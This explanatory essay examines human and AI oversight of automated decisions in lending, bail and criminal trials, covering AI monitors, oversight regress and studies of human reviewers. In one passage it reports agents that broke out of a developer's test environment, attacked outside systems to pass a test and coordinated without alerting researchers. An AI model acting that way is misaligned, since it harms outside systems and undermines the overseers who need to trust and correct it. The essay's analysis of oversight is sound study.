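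For loans, this is mostly an argument about cost. An applicant can usually wait a day, and a bank that makes ten times as many loans might be able to afford ten times as many reviewers. Software that acts within seconds is harder for people to oversee, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents' superhuman speed and scale make effective oversight difficult. Where oversight remains possible, it can be costly and can undermine the reason for using agents, which is that they work on their own.

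*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites a finding that the problem is worst where a task is easy to perform but hard to verify. Lending is one example, because a scorecard can reject an applicant instantly, but the bank never learns whether that person would have repaid. An AI overseer wouldn't learn this either, so more checking does not by itself supply the missing evidence.

Several people and bodies with no oversight product to sell have recently supported AI oversight of AI. Alan Shark, of George Mason University's school of policy and government, argues in Route Fifty's *AI auditing AI* (2025) that people alone cannot keep up with systems this complex, fast and widely used. He wants people to set the standards and interpret the results while AI does the large-scale checking. IMDA considers it impractical at scale for people to continuously oversee everything agents do, and its suggested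 controls include agents that monitor other agents. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Introducing LawZero*, proposes an AI that would estimate how likely another AI's planned action is to cause harm.

Shark and IMDA both draw only the weak conclusion, which keeps humans involved. Shark leaves the final decision to human judgment, and IMDA calls for some human review in proportion to the risk. Shark also says that AI, unlike human auditors, doesn't get tired or overlook details, but AI can overlook details too.

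The AI developer Anthropic has moved closer to the strong conclusion for one narrow kind of decision. Its programming tool, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve commands before it ran them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automated check would do this by default on several plans. Anthropic had hired 1,053 testers and shown each of them one dangerous command among the usual requests. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

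The most useful evidence for the strong conclusion is that the testers stopped only six commands that the check allowed. Together, the testers and the check would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 90 per cent. However, Anthropic was testing its own product, the testers were not working on their own projects, and the company gives no figure for harmless commands wrongly blocked. A dangerous command is also easier to define than an unfair rejection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

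### Who oversees the overseer?

If a bank needs an AI overseer because its scorecard may go wrong, and the overseer may go wrong too, the bank seems to need a second overseer, then a third. Etzioni and Etzioni traced the question of who guards the guardians to the Roman poet Juvenal, and admitted that they had no new answer. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that AI agents that monitor others face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that monitoring finds problems but does not itself prevent them. The point about prevention applies less to an overseer that can put a decision on hold than to one that only raises alerts.

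Human oversight has the same regress. A loan officer has a manager, the bank has auditors, and the auditors have a regulator. Each level is still worth having if it prevents enough harm to justify its cost. The objection doesn't prove that AI oversight must fail, but a bank that relies on AI oversight should be able to say where the checking stops and why it is safe to stop there.

Several overseers could check the same decisions, so that one catches what another misses. If each of two overseers misses 10 per cent of wrong decisions, and their misses are unrelated, only 1 per cent get past both. If the second misses 60 per cent of those the first missed, 6 per cent get past both. Shark warns that models trained on similar data may share blind spots, so the benefit depends on how different the overseers are. Extra overseers also raise more false alarms. If each wrongly holds 5 per cent of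 sound decisions, the pair could hold up to 10 per cent.

The overseers must also be willing to report one another. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis assumed that guardians would have no motives or interests of their own, which is easier to believe of a speed monitor than of a general AI pursuing a goal. *When AI Runs Itself* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten, describes how agents broke out of an AI developer's test environment, which held more than 1,200 of them, and attacked outside systems to pass a test. They coordinated on a makeshift message board, and none of them alerted a researcher. Nobody had assigned these agents to watch each other, so the incident did not test mutual oversight, but it shows that many AI systems working side by side will not necessarily report one another's misconduct.

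Another reply is to make the checks simpler at each level. The bank could put a small program above its AI overseer that counts how many rejections the overseer overturns each day and halts it if the number doubles. A person can test that program thoroughly, so the regress ends there. The circuit breaker works on this principle, and so do Ma and Nay's single-purpose agents to some extent, although they run on language models that nobody can test so thoroughly. Simple checks can enforce limits on what the overseer does, but they can't assess whether it judged a case well, such as whether it understood the hospital letter. The bank wanted a general AI for its grasp of context, and a check is simpler partly because it lacks that grasp.

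Bengio proposes making the overseer safer without making it simpler. His "Scientist AI" would have no goals of its own. It would estimate the probability that an action causes harm, and the system would block any action whose risk was too high. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the project, announces a mathematical framework for building such a predictor. An overseer without goals would have no reason to hide another system's misconduct, but it could still make mistakes. Somebody would also have to tell it what counts as harm, and a bank's customers and managers may disagree about whether rejecting someone because of their neighbourhood is harmful.

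The remaining reply is to put people at the top. Katten recommends following financial regulation, which has long required firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they use. Naming a supervisor makes clear who must answer for the overseeing AI. But a supervisor who can't control that AI would be another liability sponge. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* also raises this danger. IMDA's answer is to train human reviewers and audit how well they work, which adds another level of checking.

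The people in charge also need a fallback for when they lose confidence in the overseer. *Regulating AI Agents* says emergency off switches may not always work on agents. A bank can easily switch off a scorecard, but its officers then have to decide the loans themselves. Business Today observes that credit analysts learned their judgment from junior work, which is often the first to be automated. After some years, the bank might have nobody experienced enough to take over if it switched the system off.

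Supervisors can't reread every file, but they can measure how often the overseer is wrong. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 random files that it cleared and find ten wrong decisions. The true error rate is then probably between 0.5 and 1.8 per cent, whether the bank cleared 50,000 files that year or 50 million. At ten minutes each, the review takes 167 hours. Sampling is the best answer to the regress because the human work does not have to grow with the number of decisions, provided that the reviewers can recognise a wrong decision. It does much less for the applicants, because at an error rate of 1 per cent, 50 million cleared files would contain 500,000 wrong decisions, and the reviewers would have found only ten of them.

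## The case that some decisions need a human judge however capable AI becomes

Suppose the bank's AI overseer improved until it made fewer wrong decisions than any loan officer and treated similar applicants more consistently. The officers would lose their best practical argument for reviewing its work, but some philosophers and lawyers think some decisions would still need a human judge. Their case is clearest in a criminal trial where an AI would decide, after hearing the evidence, whether a man accused of burglary goes to prison.

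It is realistic to assume that AI can be more accurate than judges in some court decisions. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* describes an algorithm that Kleinberg and colleagues built from the records of 758,027 defendants whom police arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. In simulations, it cut missed court dates and re-arrests by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people. In another simulation, which held crime at the level the judges achieved, it jailed 40.8 per cent fewer African Americans and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanics. The article concludes that AI has to be better than people but not perfect, and that courts may even have a duty to use it when it is better.

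Bail decisions suit this kind of comparison because they rest on a prediction that can be checked against later events. It would be much harder to show that an AI reached better verdicts in burglary trials, because nobody supplies the correct verdict afterwards.

Solove and Matsumi (2024) call the claim that people decide badly and machines can do better the "Awful Human Argument". They are sceptical of it for decisions about people, partly because they think algorithms change the nature of a decision. If so, comparing the error rates of people and machines would miss that change.

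### Whether only the result matters

The law professor Eugene Volokh would let AI replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. He thinks only the result matters, not the process. The legal philosopher John Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, explains that this leaves out compliance with the law, which requires a judge to take the law into account and let it guide the decision. Volokh asks only that the decision conform to the law, meaning that it is the one the law requires, however the judge arrived at it.

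Consistency is a large part of the appeal of automated decisions. Tasioulas cites a study of the US asylum system, which assigned applications to judges at random. One judge admitted 5 per cent of applicants and another 88 per cent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that an algorithm gives the same answer in identical cases whatever the day of the week. This is true of a scorecard, but a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so a general AI would not automatically be consistent.

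Tasioulas replies that we often care how a decision was made as well as whether it was right. For example, we have reason to choose our own life partner even if a benevolent parent would choose better. This example doesn't fully support his argument, because a verdict, unlike the choice of a partner, is always made by someone else. A better example is a judge who convicts a guilty man because she dislikes his face. The verdict is correct, but the man can still complain that it wasn't based on the evidence.

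So the process matters, but an AI that convicted the man on the evidence would not wrong him in this way. Anyone who wants to keep human judges has to name something in the process that only a person can provide.

### Role-reversibility

Law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect the argument that humans judge more accurately to weaken as technology improves. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they instead defend human judgment on the basis of role-reversibility, the condition that whoever judges could in turn face judgment under the same rules. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that they think some types of robotic judging simply should not occur.

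The main example of such a decision is the verdict of a criminal jury. A juror in a burglary trial is an ordinary citizen who could later be arrested and tried by other ordinary citizens. She has a reason to be careful because she lives under the law she is applying, and the defendant hears the verdict from his equals. An AI juror might weigh the evidence better, but it would not live under the law in this way, because no court will ever try it for burglary.

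Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their case for this arrangement on democratic equality. When citizens take turns at judging and being open to judgment, the community governs itself, and no separate class of judges stands above it. If the arrangement were valuable only because it made jurors careful, the argument would again be about accuracy, and an AI that took more care would do just as well.

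Tasioulas defends a related value he calls reciprocity. Citizens use the law to plan what they do, officials use the same law to decide cases, and each side treats the other as able to reason about it. He sees the jury as extending this relationship to people without legal training. But reciprocity requires a judge who can understand and accept the law, while role-reversibility requires one who is subject to it, so an AI might meet one requirement and not the other.

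Many existing arrangements fit role-reversibility badly. A citizen who hears deportation cases does not risk deportation, and a sixty-year-old judge cannot be tried in a juvenile court. If the principle requires a real chance of changing places, it rules out these judges as well as machines. It could instead require only that the judge live under the same legal system as the person in front of her. This reading is more plausible, because the stricter one would rule out much of what courts do, but it connects the two less closely than a juror and a defendant.

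Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that robots could judge if robots could also be defendants. Changing the law to let prosecutors charge an AI would not be enough, since prosecutors can already charge companies and nobody concludes that companies should sit on juries. The AI would also need to have something to lose. If a developer deleted a convicted AI and then started an identical copy, it is hard to see what the punishment would have achieved, or whom it would have punished.

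They also concede that large gains in accuracy might outweigh role-reversibility. If juries would convict 30 of 1,000 innocent defendants and an AI would convict three, keeping juries would mean 27 more wrongful convictions. If the AI would convict 28, keeping juries would mean two more. The principle doesn't specify where between two and 27 the number becomes too high. Given this concession, role-reversibility is a strong reason to prefer human judges but not an absolute bar to replacing them.

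### Individual justice

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends a different value. Individual justice is the idea that each case must be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it. He separates it from consistency and from fairness between groups, which people often run together with it. The woman whose payments lapsed while she was in hospital could ask the bank about all of them:

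| Kind of justice | Her question to the bank |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Did you treat me like other applicants with the same record? |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Did you put me at a disadvantage because of my sex, race or another protected characteristic? |
| Individual justice | Did you consider my own case, whatever other borrowers did? |

A bank that rejected everyone with three recent missed payments would be consistent, and the rule might affect every group equally. But the bank would still fail an applicant, because nobody would have asked why she missed the payments.

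Statistical systems have an inherent difficulty with individual justice. Daly explains in *Artificial Administration in Action* that the COMPAS software compares information about an offender with data on a similar group, rather than predicting the specific likelihood that he will commit another crime. If 60 in 100 people with records like his reoffended, the software can rate him as high risk, but it cannot determine whether he resembles the 60 or the 40. More data would allow narrower groups, but the figure would still come from other people.

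According to *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022), every such rule serves some people badly through no fault of their own, and in most cases nobody can identify these exceptions in advance. A decision-maker who could identify them would correct the rule. The paper argues that individuals have a right to be an exception. This doesn't automatically favour a human reviewer, since an officer with the same file as the scorecard can't identify the exceptions either. She needs to be able to find out more, for example by asking about the hospital stay.

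The objection to generalising is strongest when the state punishes someone. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that tools such as COMPAS infringe the right to be treated as an individual, and that making them fairer between groups would not solve this. She relies on negative retributivism, the view that the state may punish people only if they deserve it, and no more than they deserve. A man who committed a burglary deserves punishment for it, but he doesn't deserve extra punishment because people who resemble him committed later crimes. Greater accuracy does not help, because even a very reliable prediction is about something he hasn't done.

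This is a good argument against punishing people based on predictions, but it applies whether a human or an AI makes them. A human judge who adds a year to a sentence because the defendant "looks like the type" infringes the same right. An AI that weighed the fingerprints, the alibi and the witness statements to decide whether the man committed the burglary would be judging a past act rather than predicting a future one.

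Binns's stronger claim, that only people can provide individual justice, depends on what counts as generalising. A juror who disbelieves a witness because he keeps changing his story is judging him by how other people behave when they lie. If individual justice rules this out, no human court has ever provided it. If it requires only that the judge consider any relevant fact and be ready to depart from the usual pattern, an AI might be able to provide it. The overseer that asked the woman about her missed payments was already doing part of this.

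Individual justice is a powerful objection to scorecards but a weaker one to a general AI that reasons about a case as a person does. Such an AI could be said to be generalising from the past cases it was trained on, however well it discusses the new one, but judges are also trained largely on past cases, and it would be odd to disqualify them for that. The difference must lie in how a judge uses what she has learned, and the argument would not exclude an AI that used it in the same way. It remains an open question whether any AI does, and a persuasive written judgment would not be enough to show it.

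Binns also identifies two difficulties with using human judgment in automated systems. The first is reconciling individual justice with consistency and fairness. If one officer excuses the hospital stay and another doesn't, identical applicants will get different answers, even if both officers considered the woman's case carefully. The second is that people may receive individual justice unequally. A bank might give wealthy customers a personal manager who listens to their explanations, and assess everyone else by scorecard alone. A bank that sends only borderline scores to officers creates a similar inequality without intending to.

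### Whether there should be a right to a human decision

EU data protection law already grants something like a right to a human decision. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq asks whether such a right is well justified, focusing on decisions by the state.

He first considers what the right could mean. People choose the data and settings for every automated system, so in a loose sense every automated decision already involves a human. The right is meaningful only if it requires human judgment after the system has classified a particular person.

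One of his examples shows why people want this. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost federal housing assistance because she failed an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq considers four grounds for a right to a human decision and rejects each as a general justification. On accuracy, he observes that US courts expect a process to keep the risk of error acceptably low across many cases, not to guarantee each person a correct result. He finds that machine learning will often make fewer mistakes than people on tasks that either could do. He also does not think a return to human decisions would cure errors that fall mainly on one race or sex, because human errors can follow the same pattern and may be more frequent.

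The other grounds are a person's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to give reasoned and individual decisions, and wider effects on society. Huq takes the first of these more seriously than the worry about accuracy. Someone who cannot explain her side may feel powerless, and she may have information that would correct the result or justify an exception. He still concludes that this interest doesn't support a general right to a human decision. An AI that could take in her explanation and act on it would at least weaken the case for a human decision, although she might not feel that anyone had listened.

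He is also wary of arguments that appeal to "dignity" or "autonomy" without defining them, and cites a survey that found five meanings of "dignity" in US Supreme Court opinions alone. Tasioulas can answer this complaint better than most, since he defines rational autonomy as the capacity to step back from one's desires, weigh the reasons for and against an action, and act on the resulting judgment.

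In place of a right to a human decision, Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which people could enforce in court. The right covers due process, privacy and equality as well as accurate scores. Its advantage for people like Taylor is that it puts pressure on the agency to fix a bad system for everybody, including those whose files no conscientious person ever opens. But a system that is well calibrated overall can still be wrong about Taylor. The due process part of the right would have to give her a way to get the error corrected, and the natural way is for a person or a capable AI to look at her case.

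Preferring human judgment can also produce worse results. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city returned to human decisions and found defective pipes at a far lower rate. None of the arguments for a human judge applied, because the city was looking for defective pipes rather than judging people.

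Huq disagrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson less than the titles of their papers suggest. He limits machine decisions to high-volume tasks with enough past data to make good predictions, such as welfare, hiring and bail. This excludes many of the questions that trials now settle. He also says the state should not use machines where a decision involves moral judgment, or where there is nothing suitable to predict, so he would not let an AI decide the burglary verdict either.

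Huq's limits depend mainly on what the technology can do, so progress in AI could weaken them. He expected machine learning's difficulty with questions of cause and effect to matter less within perhaps a decade, and an AI that could handle evidence and moral argument would put more and more of his limits in doubt. The same progress would not affect role-reversibility, unless the gain in accuracy was large enough to outweigh it.

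Giving judges' authority to AI could also concentrate power. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* is optimistic about bias, but considers this shift of authority a far greater long-term threat because it might undermine judicial independence. A government that wants to jail its critics has to find enough willing judges or frighten others into complying. If one AI decided every case, the government might only need to change that AI. This is a reason to keep some people who can refuse, even if they judge less accurately. It doesn't show that every case needs a person, because several AI systems under separate control might also keep power divided, and frightened judges have often gone along with governments.

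### Who answers for the decision

When people ask who will answer for an AI's decision, they may want someone to pay for the harm, explain the decision or take the blame. A human judge is more necessary for some of these than for others.

Compensation depends least on having a human judge. If the bank wrongly rejects the woman, a court can order it to compensate her whether an officer or an AI made the mistake. The bank also has more money to pay her than the officer does. She needs a law that makes the bank liable and a way to prove her case.

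Explanation is harder, and Tasioulas sets four requirements for it. An explanation has to exist, and the person affected by the decision has to be able to understand it. It also has to justify the decision, not just describe what caused it, and that justification has to be what actually produced the decision.

He gives the example of a system that learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the picture. Its answers may have been overwhelmingly correct, but snow doesn't make an animal a wolf. Lex Machina, which predicts the outcome of US patent cases, uses data such as the names of the judges and law firms. A company that lost its case could not accept the name of its law firm as a legal reason, however well that name predicted the result.

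The last step, giving the reasons that actually produced the decision, is the hardest for an AI that writes fluently. Volokh would be content if an AI judge gave reasons that supported its decision, even if something else had produced it. Tasioulas calls this "fool's gold". A man convicted of burglary wants to know that the evidence led to the verdict, and an explanation written afterwards can't assure him of that, however good it is.

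Human judges also rationalise, and Huq concludes that transparency does not meaningfully separate people from machines. Tasioulas expects defenders of AI to object that real judges often fall short of the ideal. He leaves that open to investigation, but sees value in the mere possibility that a human judge will meet it. That possibility does little for a defendant whose judge falls short. If researchers could show that an AI's stated reasons had produced its verdict, the AI would do better on this point than a judge whose reasons nobody can test. An AI should therefore be held to a standard of explanation, but the need for explanation does not justify excluding AI permanently.

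The best argument for a human judge is that she can be blamed for her decisions. Tasioulas argues that a human judge freely commits herself to the law, to applying it faithfully and to the particular decision she makes, so the people she judges can hold her to those commitments. He thinks this has value even for someone who believes she decided wrongly. He also thinks an AI cannot stand back and choose whether to commit itself, and that this includes the general AI that computer scientists such as Stuart Russell anticipate. The argument would not apply to an AI that could make that choice, just as the argument from role-reversibility would not apply to a robot defendant.

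As support, he reports the psychologist Mandeep Dhami's finding that offenders she had worked with preferred a human judge even when they knew that the human might make more errors. Dhami would prefer the algorithm. The offenders' preference deserves some weight, though it could have a simpler explanation, such as a hope that a person would be lenient.

Tasioulas accepts that the people who designed an AI judge and decided to use it remain responsible for it. But he says they answer to everyone the system affects, as a group, whereas a human judge answers to each person she judges for her decision about them. He leaves open how much accuracy we should give up for this more personal kind of responsibility.

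### When the human only signs

Putting a person's name on a decision does not make them personally responsible for it if the AI has in effect already decided. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this person's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, protecting the system and the people who built it.

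A judge who signs sixty AI verdicts a day has no time to read the evidence, but if a verdict turns out to be wrong, the newspapers will print her name. The man she convicted can blame her, even though no person actually judged him. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds that the European right to refuse solely automated decisions rests on a misconception about how human judgment and automated systems work together.

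A judge can answer for a verdict only if she is free to reach a different one, but that freedom can lead to more wrong verdicts if the AI is more accurate than she is. Suppose the AI gets 97 verdicts in 100 right and the judge, working alone, gets 90. If she always follows the AI, her review changes nothing and three verdicts are wrong, compared with ten if she always follows her own view. She could improve on the AI only by overriding it selectively and, like the loan officer, being right in more than half of her overrides.

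A court could limit the harm from a human judge's mistakes by letting her overrule the AI in one direction only. She could acquit a defendant the AI would convict, but not the reverse. Her mistakes would then free some guilty people without sending any more innocent people to prison. Similarly, a bank could let its officers approve applicants the AI would reject. In both cases, a person could show mercy or consider unusual circumstances, and would have real control over some outcomes. But she could not properly answer for an AI's conviction or rejection unless she also had time to consider overruling it.

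### Which decisions the arguments cover

The arguments do not apply equally to everything that software decides. A rough sorting looks like this:

| Decision | Role-reversibility | Individual justice | A person to answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal verdict | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Bail | Fairly strong | Strong | Strong |
| Welfare benefit | Moderate | Fairly strong | Fairly strong |
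| Loan | Weak | Moderate | Moderate |
| Card-fraud alert | None | Very weak | Very weak |

A criminal verdict is the clearest case because a community condemns one of its members for something he did, and may take away his freedom. A bail decision can also take away the freedom of someone no court has convicted, so individual justice matters a great deal there too. But the evidence that machines predict better is also most striking for bail. Anyone who defends human bail judges has to accept that keeping them may mean more people in jail.

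Role-reversibility has little bearing on bank loans. A bank isn't judging the applicant on behalf of her fellow citizens, and she may be able to try another bank, whereas a welfare claimant deals with the state and usually has nowhere else to apply. A loan applicant who missed three payments can still reasonably want somebody to consider why. If an AI can do that well and the bank pays for the AI's mistakes, the remaining case for a human loan officer is fairly weak.

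Probably none of the three arguments applies to a card-fraud alert. The software blocks a payment, the customer confirms by text message that she made it, and the payment goes through a minute later. Nobody has condemned her, and a human judge would only keep her waiting. But if the bank closes her account or reports her to the police because of the same alert, she faces an accusation and has good reason to want a person to hear her answer.

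## Do human reviewers make automated decisions fairer?

Whether human review makes yes-or-no decisions more accurate depends on how often the system is wrong (*e*), what share of its wrong decisions the reviewer catches (*c*), and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer wrongly overturns (*w*):

*error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w*

The first term counts the mistakes the reviewer misses, and the second counts the ones the reviewer adds. Suppose a loan officer catches half of a scorecard's errors and wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct decisions:

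| Scorecard's error rate | Errors corrected per 1,000 files | Errors added per 1,000 files | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 27 | 7.7% |
| 5.7% | 28 | 28 | 5.7% |
| 2% | 10 | 29 | 3.9% |

The officer is equally good in every row, but review does more harm than good once the scorecard's error rate falls below *w ÷ (c + w)*, which is 5.7 per cent for this officer. If a bank bought a better scorecard and kept the same officers, a review meant to protect applicants could therefore start to harm them.

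The officer's rates might change too. *c* will fall if the new scorecard makes only mistakes that are hard to spot, and *w* will fall if officers learn to trust it and override it less often. The bank has to measure both rates again whenever it changes the model.

### Working it out for each group

An average over all applicants can hide who gains from review. The formula can also be written as *w + e(1 − c − w)*, so an officer who treats two groups alike shrinks the gap between their error rates to (1 − c − w) of its former size, or 47 per cent in the example. Suppose the scorecard is wrong about 4 per cent of applicants in group A and 10 per cent in group B:

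| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 4% | 10% | 6 points |
| Officer equally accurate for both | 4.9% | 7.7% | 2.8 points |
| Officer less accurate for group B | 4.9% | 12.4% | 7.5 points |

In the second row, review cuts the gap by more than half, but partly by making decisions about group A worse. In the third row, the officer catches only 30 per cent of the errors about group B and wrongly overturns 6 per cent of the correct decisions. Review then leaves both groups worse off and widens the gap between them.

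The bank should also make this calculation separately for wrongful approvals and wrongful rejections, because an officer who overturns only approvals can lower the total error rate while turning away more good customers.

The rules often require testing only the scorecard, which would reveal none of this. Talia Gillis points out in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* that Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a human decision-maker for high-impact cases but tests only the software for bias. She and two co-authors built a formal model in which removing a protected characteristic from an algorithm can increase the final disparity if the person using it is biased. For example, a loan officer may wrongly believe that women repay much less often than men. If he knows the score already takes sex into account, he has little reason to adjust it, but if the bank removes sex from the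 model, he may mark women down himself by more than the data justify.

### When people have the same facts as the machine

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how people combine a risk score with their own judgment. They trained a model on US court records to predict whether a defendant, if released before trial, would miss court or be arrested again. The model combined many small decision trees and used five facts, including age, type of offence and number of previous arrests. It was about as accurate as tools American courts use.

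In June 2018, 554 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each estimated the risk for 25 defendants. Some saw the model's score and others did not. They earned more for better estimates. Green and Chen then counted how often each method gave a risk of 50 per cent or more to a defendant who in fact caused no trouble:

| Method | Defendants wrongly rated high-risk |
|---|---|
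| People without the score | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 14.8% |
| Score alone | 10.1% |

People's estimates were more accurate with the score than without it, but less accurate than the score alone. People who felt more confident tended to do worse. Participants' opinions of the score's accuracy were not significantly related to how accurate it had been on the defendants they saw.

The score also affected people's estimates differently for black and white defendants. When the score was higher than people's unaided estimates, seeing it moved the average estimate 68 per cent of the way towards the score for black defendants and 54 per cent for white defendants. People's estimates were higher than the score 30 per cent of the time for black defendants and 22 per cent of the time for white defendants.

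Once Green and Chen accounted for the defendants' records, race had no significant link with how far people departed from the score. The second difference arose because people were reacting to previous arrests and convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the model had already counted. A loan officer makes the same mistake by marking an applicant down for missed payments that have already lowered her score.

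The score moved people's rate of false alarms about 39 per cent of the way from their unaided rate to the model's, for both races. The experiment doesn't show that the score made people's errors more unequal overall, but people who had it still wrongly rated 18.3 per cent of black defendants as high-risk, compared with 9 per cent of white defendants.

The participants were laypeople reading short profiles, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) notes that people in such studies only make predictions, while experts make actual decisions. Race and gender were the only facts in the profiles that the model lacked. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people can improve a score by thinking harder about the same facts, and here they couldn't. Green and Chen later ran experiments on lending as well as bail. According to *Unexpected Consequences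 of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, people who saw risk scores showed additional bias and became more averse to risk.

### Professionals overseeing a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a similar test with people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier either added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for work, or decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

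One group of professionals decided alone. A second received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received advice from a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less so. Both AIs were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI might lead them to discriminate.

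The warning did not protect the applicants. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to favour men and discriminate against Italians. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

But they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Reviewers can therefore ignore a system's advice often enough to lose the benefit of its accuracy while still being influenced by its bias.

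Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Their data support the milder claim that people's stated preferences affected their choices just as much with either AI as without one.

The payment scheme also matters, because it rewarded professionals for choosing applicants who performed well, not for being fair. In interviews with 13 participants, people likewise put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends providing such guidance and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases, but the experiment tested neither measure.

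### Following too much and following too little

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of omission, the reviewer fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when an officer skips a file that the scorecard did not flag. In an error of commission, the reviewer follows the system despite evidence against it, as when the officer confirms a rejection with the hospital's letter in front of him. Both errors lower *c*. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to trust a system less than its record justifies, and it raises *w*.

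Human reviewers have both trusted algorithms too much and wrongly overruled them. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reports that London police officers using live facial recognition judged computer matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges have often jailed defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing. Green also cites studies in which judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

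Giving judges a recommendation may change their decisions very little. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score before deciding on release. According to Green and Chen, the tool recommended immediate release without bail money for 90 per cent of defendants. The share actually released this way rose only slightly, to 35 per cent, then fell back towards its old level, and racial disparities did not change.

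It is hard to tell how many of the judges' overrides were mistakes. A jailed defendant can't miss his court date, so nobody learns whether he would have if released. A judge may also have heard something at the hearing that the score left out. The racial pattern is harder to excuse, but it would not by itself prove bias if what judges heard differed between the groups.

The same difficulty affects the law. The EU's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to guard against automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that proving this bias requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. In a hiring case, the software company and the employer may define fairness differently, so there may be no agreed right answer to compare with. According to the paper, expert testimony is the only workable kind of proof for now.

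### Where reviewers have helped

The best evidence for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a statistical tool to score reports of child neglect and abuse. The score estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and call workers then decide whether to investigate ("screen in") the report. For a time, the tool miscalculated some details of families' previous contact with child welfare services, so workers saw the wrong scores.

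*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) compared the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have shown. When the displayed score was too low, workers were more likely to screen in the case for investigation than that score warranted. They screened in about 30 per cent of the cases with the lowest displayed scores. Very high scores triggered an investigation unless a supervisor agreed to drop the case, yet workers screened in only 66 per cent of these cases. They were more likely to override the trigger when the correct score would not have set it off.

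They could do this because they had heard the call themselves and could look up the family's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, which summarises the study, attributes their success to this access and to their freedom to disagree.

The workers did not catch every faulty score. When the displayed score was too high, they clearly corrected for it only among the highest scores. Some caution about overriding high scores makes sense, because ignoring one may leave a child in danger, while ignoring a low score risks an unnecessary investigation. The comparison also treats the corrected score as the standard, so it shows that workers noticed faulty numbers, but not that every decision was right for the child.

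*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examines fairness in the same county over four years. If the tool had decided alone, the gap between the rates at which it screened in black and white children would have been 20 per cent. The workers' decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. In interviews, they described weighing the whole situation and allowing for the tool's limitations. This is the clearest case of reviewers narrowing a racial gap in practice. However, it does not show that they investigated the right families, because they could have narrowed the gap by missing black children in danger or by investigating white families needlessly.

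*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) provides a more controlled test. It analysed a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which it was decided at random whether the judge saw a defendant's score from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple points system that many US courts use. Seeing the score did not improve the judge's decisions about cash bail, and replacing the judge with the score would have made them worse. Relying on the score alone would also have led to unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

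This result seems to conflict with the New York simulation in which an algorithm outperformed judges, but that algorithm learned from hundreds of thousands of local cases. A court choosing between people and software needs to test its own judges against the software it would use.

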